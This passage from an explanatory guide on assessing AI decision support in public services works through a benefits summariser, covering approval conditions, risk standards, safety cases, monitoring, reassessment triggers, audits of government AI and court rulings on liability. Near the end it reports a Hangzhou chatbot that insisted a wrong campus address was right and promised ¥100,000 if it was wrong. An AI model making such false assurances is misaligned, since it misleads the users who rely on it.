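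| EU AI Act | Use on the high-risk list | Developer, and deployers of public services | Developer declares compliance for most listed uses | Only for serious incidents | Database entry with a summary, except for policing, migration and asylum |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Organisation chooses to follow it | Organisation | Whoever the organisation names | No, but it recommends monitoring | Organisation decides |
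| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Health software in England | Clinical safety officers of developer and deployer | Senior management of each | In advance for each hazard, then through incident records | Nothing required |
| FDA, device | Software fails any of the four conditions | Developer | FDA, unless the type is exempt | Only for deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | FDA's decisions and summaries |
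| FDA, not a device | Software meets all four conditions | Nobody has to | Nobody has to | No | Nothing required |

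## Deciding on approval, setting conditions and reopening the decision

The director of the benefits programme has the impact assessment and must decide whether caseworkers may use the summariser. The forecast of 80 wrongly stopped payments a year is not enough to make this decision, because it covers only the 400 files in which the summary omits a report that should have kept a payment going. Caseworkers also miss such reports when they work without any software.

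Suppose another 1,600 files a year contain a report of this kind and the summary mentions it. Caseworkers who use only the file wrongly stop the payment in 25% of these cases. With the summary, they wrongly stop it in 40% of cases when the summary omits the report and in 10% when the summary mentions it. The phone call before each stop would also be new and would catch half of the errors.

| Arrangement | Wrong stops where the summary omits the report | Wrong stops where it mentions the report | Total per year |
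|---|---|---|---|
| Present practice | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Phone call only | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Summariser only | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Both | 80 | 80 | 160 |

The top and bottom rows differ by 340 wrong stops a year, but the phone call alone would prevent 250 of those. Adding the summariser prevents the other 90, although wrong stops rise from 50 to 80 among the people whose reports it omits.

### The four choices

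Before choosing, the director should check which of these numbers somebody has measured. If nobody has tested the phone call, it might catch anywhere from 10% to 90% of the errors, and the total with both measures could range from 288 to 32. The summariser reduces the total at either extreme, but whether the remaining harm is tolerable depends on how many errors the phone call catches.

Approval without conditions makes sense when the forecast harm is acceptable across its whole plausible range and the forecast doesn't depend on a safeguard that the agency might later drop. Few systems that affect people's income will meet both criteria.

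*Approval with conditions* suits a system that is acceptable only with particular safeguards. If the phone call is one of these safeguards, caseworkers are not allowed to stop payments based on a summary in a week when nobody is free to make the calls.

A *limited trial* is useful when the plausible range includes both acceptable and unacceptable results and a small number of cases could narrow it. The agency could generate summaries for a month without showing them to anyone, as Penda did with its hidden alerts, and count the omissions at no risk to claimants. It would have to show caseworkers some summaries to find out what they do with them in real work. That kind of trial needs an end date, or the agency may use the tool for years without ever approving it.

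*Refusal* is right when the remaining harm is too great and nobody can reduce it, or when a simpler change brings most of the benefit. A director without the staff to monitor the summariser could reasonably introduce the phone call alone. But refusing the summariser would also harm people, because 90 more a year would wrongly lose their payments than with both measures.

### Standards for acceptable risk

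The easiest standard to explain is that a new system should be *no worse than current practice*. French railways have long used a version that requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. This standard stops people from rejecting an improvement because it is imperfect, but it is easy to meet when the current service is bad. The summariser meets it even without the phone call, with 320 wrong stops compared with 500 under current practice. A fairer comparison is with the best service the agency could run without the tool.

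Another standard is that risk be *as low as reasonably practicable*, a phrase from British health and safety law. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Under this standard, the agency has to keep looking for improvements even after the system beats current practice.

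As a further precaution, a second reader could check the original file. Suppose this takes an hour per file and catches a third of the remaining errors. Checking all 20,000 files would prevent about 53 wrong stops, or one for every 375 hours of checking. But a wrong stop can happen only in a file where somebody proposes to stop the payment. If 3,000 proposed stops a year remain after the phone call, checking only those files would prevent the same 53 errors, at about 56 hours each. It would be hard to call 56 hours of checking grossly disproportionate to the loss of someone's income and possibly their home.

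Nobody has fixed what counts as gross disproportion, and the agency pays for the precaution while the claimant bears the risk. An agency judging its own costs may easily find every precaution too expensive.

A *fixed limit* on severe harm protects individuals from having their losses outweighed by other people's gains. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has suggested an annual risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most that industry may impose on a member of the public. Suppose the director will tolerate no more than six evictions a year. If one wrong stop in 20 ends in eviction, the summariser with the phone call leads to eight, which exceeds the limit. But it would be perverse to reject it for that reason and keep the present practice, which leads to 25.

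Applying the limit to the whole service, with or without the tool, resolves the problem. Present practice then also exceeds the limit, as does the phone call alone, with 12 or 13 evictions. Using the summariser, the phone call and the second reader together leaves about 107 wrong stops and about five evictions, which is within the limit.

The standards work best together. The Health and Safety Executive sets an upper limit on risk and requires employers to reduce even the risks that fall below it as far as reasonably practicable. For decision support, the approver should also compare the system with the best service available without it, because a system could meet the limit and still do worse than that service.

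### A short safety case

A *safety case* consists of a claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use, evidence for the claim, and an argument connecting the two. People tend to neglect the argument. For example, a test might show that the tool omits a vital report from 2% of summaries, but this supports a claim about evictions only if the argument also covers what caseworkers, phone staff and landlords do when a report is missing.

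Suppose the agency has now run the tests on closed files and made some trial phone calls. It could make the following claim:

> Caseworkers can use the current version of the summariser in missed-appointment cases for the next 12 months. With the phone call and second reader in place, wrong stops will lead to no more than six evictions a year, and there will be fewer wrong stops than with the same safeguards but no summariser.

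| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers make fewer wrong stops with the summary | On closed files where the payment should continue, 16% wrong with it and 25% without | Caseworkers read less of the file once they are used to the tool |
| The phone call catches at least 44% of wrong stops | 58 of 100 calls to claimants with known disabilities revealed the disability (lower 95% limit 48%) | Staff rush the calls, or claimants don't answer |
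| The second reader catches at least a third of the rest | Readers caught 36 of 80 wrong decisions on closed files (lower limit 35%) | The reader sees the summary first, or misses the same cases as the call |
| At most one wrong stop in 20 leads to eviction | Housing records of people who won their payments back on appeal | People who never appeal fare worse |

The 44% follows from the limit of six evictions, which corresponds to 120 wrong stops. The service stays below that number if the call catches at least 44% of the errors, missing no more than 56% (320 × 0.56 × ⅔ ≈ 120).

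The last step is the weakest, because the people least able to appeal may also be the most at risk of eviction. If the true rate is one in ten, the service will cause about 11 evictions. Before deciding on the other offices, the director could approve the summariser in one office for three months and find out what happens to everybody whose payment stops there.

The approval would then carry these conditions:

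- Only caseworkers deciding missed-appointment cases may open the summaries.
- Nobody stops a payment until a member of staff has spoken to the claimant, by phone or in person.
- The second reader works from the original file, without the summary or the first caseworker's reasons.
- The supplier gives 30 days' notice of any change to the model and keeps the old version available.
- The agency keeps enough staff to work without the summariser.

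The last condition makes a *stop rule* usable, because an agency that has already cut the jobs the tool was meant to replace cannot easily turn the tool off.

Each quarter, reviewers reread a random 300 stopped payments. If the forecast is right, about 11 of these will have been stopped wrongly. The operations manager suspends the summariser if the reviewers find 18 or more, which would happen about 3% of the time if the forecast were right and about 80% of the time if the true rate had doubled. The manager also suspends it at once if the phone calls lapse, or if the agency traces a sixth eviction in 12 months to wrongly stopped payments. Caseworkers then go back to reading whole files, reviewers recheck the quarter's other stopped payments, and only the director can restart the tool. The agency should agree these rules beforehand, because people who have come to rely on a tool will find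 reasons to keep it running.

Safety cases can make people wrongly confident that a system is safe. An RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that those preparing its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. The benefits agency should therefore have someone outside the project challenge the argument, starting with the right-hand column of the table.

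### Monitoring after approval

The random review is the most important part of monitoring, because it includes cases where nobody suspects an error. Reviewers must read the original file before they see the summary or the decision.

Incident reports are cheaper and sometimes faster, but they undercount harm. A caseworker can report an omission from a summary only if she notices it, and by then she has usually avoided the mistake. The claimant notices the harm but has never seen the summary, so cannot report it as the cause. Staff who learn that a benefit was wrongly stopped may record it as a colleague's carelessness rather than an error in the summary.

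Even people who know exactly what went wrong can have trouble reporting it. In early 2026, Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, falsely linked a Munich publishing house to subscription scams. According to the judgment of the city's regional court, LG München I (2026), the publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and pointed them to an online form. They filled it in, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. If a company with lawyers had got only that far after three weeks, the agency can't expect much from a complaints form for people with memory loss.

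The agency can estimate how many errors its reports miss by having reviewers check whether a report, complaint or appeal had already identified each of the 11 or so wrong stops in the quarterly sample. If only two had been identified, the reports capture roughly one error in five. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 48%. Even at 48%, reports would miss more than half of the errors, so a quarter with no reports is not evidence that no one was harmed.

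A review of files can't show what happened to people afterwards. Staff should therefore contact a random sample of claimants three months after their payments stopped, whether or not they appealed, and ask about rent, debts and health. People staff can't reach may be the worst off, so the agency should record their outcomes as unknown and try to visit some of them.

### Changes that reopen the decision

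The approval covers a particular model, prompt, group of users and purpose. If one of them changes, some of the evidence may no longer apply.

| Change | Evidence in doubt | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier updates the model | Omission rate, and how readily caseworkers follow the summary | Old and new versions on the same files, then the caseworker experiment |
| Agency rewrites the prompt | Omission rate | Same files |
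| Housing team gets access | How often readers check the file | Experiment with housing staff |
| Agency uses summaries to look for fraud | Nearly everything, including severity | Whole assessment |
| Agency loses staff | Share of errors that the call and second reader catch | Test calls and planted errors |

Staff losses are easy to overlook as a reason to reopen an approval because the software stays the same. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called human review “untenable” after cuts to the department. An approval that relied on human review there would need reopening, even if the model and prompt had not changed.

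A model update can invalidate earlier evidence even when the new model is better. Suppose an update halves the number of summaries that omit a vital report, from 400 to 200. Caseworkers come to trust the tool more, and the share who stop the payment after an omission rises from 40% to 80%. The number of wrong decisions before the phone call stays at 160, although a test of the summaries alone would have shown a large improvement.

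Updates can also happen without notice. In the Munich dispute, the publisher recorded similar false overviews on 20 January, 26 January and 10 February. Later searches returned text warning readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. Google attributed the change to revision through machine learning. An investigator who first tried the search in the spring would have found nothing wrong, but the false version could still have returned.

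The agency can keep a fixed set of a few hundred difficult files, including every file that has led to a wrong stop, and run each new version on them before caseworkers see it. This test shows whether old errors have come back, but detecting new kinds of error may require new files.

Official rules on reassessment are looser than this. According to *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), the memorandum that OMB's M-25-21 replaced required continuous monitoring and regular re-evaluation of risk, while M-25-21 requires a reassessment schedule but lets each agency decide its frequency and depth. Canadian government guidance exempts some modifications from reassessment. Even when reassessment is required, the questionnaire's score hardly reflects the omission rate.

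### Do assessments change decisions?

US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the required practices to their high-impact uses of AI or stop using them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that, of the 28 agencies its journalists asked, some had complied, some had reclassified their systems or still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. The article describes 15 agencies by name, most of which fall into four groups.

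| Response | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Paused, retired or removed some uses | Labor, NASA, Veterans Affairs, State |
| Reclassified uses as not high-impact | Energy, Environmental Protection Agency |
| Listed no high-impact uses | National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration |
| Did not reply and had posted no update | Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security |

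The deadline had some effect. Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or returned them to a pre-deployment stage, and completed the compliance entries for the 90 that stayed in use. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued anything below the standard. However, the article doesn't establish that an assessment found a danger in any of these systems. Agencies may have used the deadline to remove tools that nobody wanted.

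Some of the claimed compliance was incomplete. A NASA spokesperson said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but the agency's inventory listed the monitoring protocols as unfinished and the independent review as not done. The five silent departments are harder to judge, because an agency can do the work without publishing it, and Homeland Security had been partly shut down for more than 50 days.

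Reclassification can be legitimate. The two uses that the Department of Energy reclassified were Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and most uses of an office assistant are harmless. But the invented match in the Birmingham case also came from a Copilot search.

The Small Business Administration reported in April that it had no high-impact AI uses, but its inspector general disagreed in September. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) describes a pilot for detecting pandemic loan fraud that was missing from the agency's inventory. Managers told the inspector general that the pilot wasn't high-impact, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The agency has since agreed to develop a better way of identifying high-impact uses.

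The most direct evidence about testing comes from the province of Ontario, not from Canada's federal scheme. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how a procurement agency, Supply Ontario, approved 20 suppliers of AI scribes, which write medical notes from recorded consultations. Each supplier ran two simulated consultations through its product, and clinicians checked the notes. All 20 products made errors. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, nine invented information, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test.

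Supply Ontario approved them all anyway. The accuracy of the notes counted for 20 of 530 points, or 4%, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. A supplier needed 371 points in total, with no minimum score for accuracy. The average approved supplier scored 405, including 12 for accuracy, so it would have passed by 22 points without any accuracy points.

The test found serious errors, but under the scoring rules they could hardly affect the result. Two recordings are too few to estimate error rates, and doctors are supposed to check the notes. The auditor also found that the province had not yet established who would track government AI projects after approval, or how and when.

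Evidence about the federal Canadian scheme is less direct. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 systems in the government's first public AI register. They found that 86% were for internal use, and that the entries described technical capabilities but left out the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that the systems require of staff. They call the result "visibility without contestability", because the entries give people little they could use to challenge a decision.

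Their study covers the register and not the impact assessments, so it can't show whether assessments changed any decisions. Published assessments have a similar limitation, because they describe systems that went ahead. A project abandoned after an unfavourable assessment may leave no public trace, so the public record probably understates the effect of assessments. A government could fix this by also publishing a list of the projects it refused, withdrew or redesigned, with reasons.

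### Criticisms and replies

Critics object that organisations assess themselves, as in the loan-fraud pilot. Managers who want a system have a reason to decide that the strict rules don't apply to it. Outsiders know less about the work, and there are too few of them to assess everything, but an inspector general could check a random sample of the uses that agencies classify as low-risk, where self-interest does the most damage.

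Assessment can also become paperwork without testing. In Ontario, suppliers declared that they had the required security and privacy documents, and 11 of the 20 were approved without submitting any outside audit report or certificate. Suppliers also produced their test notes out of the evaluators' sight, so they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result. Langevin cites a 2023 study in which fewer than 40% of the actions required by earlier federal AI policies could be verified. Paperwork is still useful, provided somebody has the power to act on it. Ontario's auditor needed the clinicians' comments and the scoring sheets on file to show that the errors had not mattered.

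Timing is a harder problem because, by the time a system is ready to test, the organisation has spent the money and promised the savings. The US deadline applied partly to systems already in use, and the *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a Canadian consultation document, lists the timing of publication among the scheme's challenges. But nobody can measure the errors of a system that doesn't exist yet. The solution is to decide once before buying and again after testing. Before buying anything, the benefits agency can decide whether it would accept any software between a claimant's medical evidence and the person who stops her income, and write down the limit on evictions. After testing, it only has to compare the results with that limit, which it set before it had a stake in approving the system.

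Affected people have little say in most of these schemes. Langevin notes that M-25-21 encourages agencies to consult the public, whereas the earlier memorandum required a plain-language public notice and, for systems affecting people's rights, a way to opt out. Claimants can contribute useful information without evaluating a language model, though officials sometimes object that they can't do so and that consultation is slow. Claimants know whether they answer calls from unfamiliar numbers, whether they would mention a brain injury to a stranger, and how long a landlord will wait. This information bears directly on the phone call and the eviction rate, the most uncertain parts of the agency's safety case.

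### Who answers for a false output

As of 2026, courts have not settled on one way to divide responsibility between providers and users. They generally hold lawyers personally responsible for filing invented citations. In one case reported in Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*, a US federal judge barred a lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

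German courts have held companies responsible for what their systems tell the public. The Munich court granted the publisher an interim injunction against Google on 28 May. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the court treated the overview as Google's own statement because it made assertions that appeared in none of the cited pages. The court also rejected the argument that users could check the links. Earlier that month, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against a cosmetic surgery clinic whose chatbot had given its two directors specialist titles they didn't hold (Eckert, 2026, *When AI chatbots lie, companies are liable*). The clinic was a deployer, so a company can be responsible for such statements even if it didn't develop the model.

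The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite result. A chatbot gave a user the wrong address for a university campus, insisted that the address was right and promised ¥100,000 if it was wrong. According to Liang, the court held that the promise did not bind the provider and that a provider is not liable for an error unless it was at fault. The provider had warned users about mistakes and taken reasonable technical precautions. Cai, in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, adds that the user had shown no actual harm.

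The laws differ, and so do the plaintiffs' situations. The user in Hangzhou had seen the warnings and could check the address, whereas the publisher in Munich could not control what strangers read about it. The benefits claimant is in much the same position as the publisher, since a warning on the caseworker's screen does not help her. However, none of these rulings concerns a government decision about an individual, and she would normally have to appeal the decision itself. The German position may also change. The Hamm ruling can go to the Federal Court of Justice, and So (2026), in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, reports that Google was preparing to appeal.
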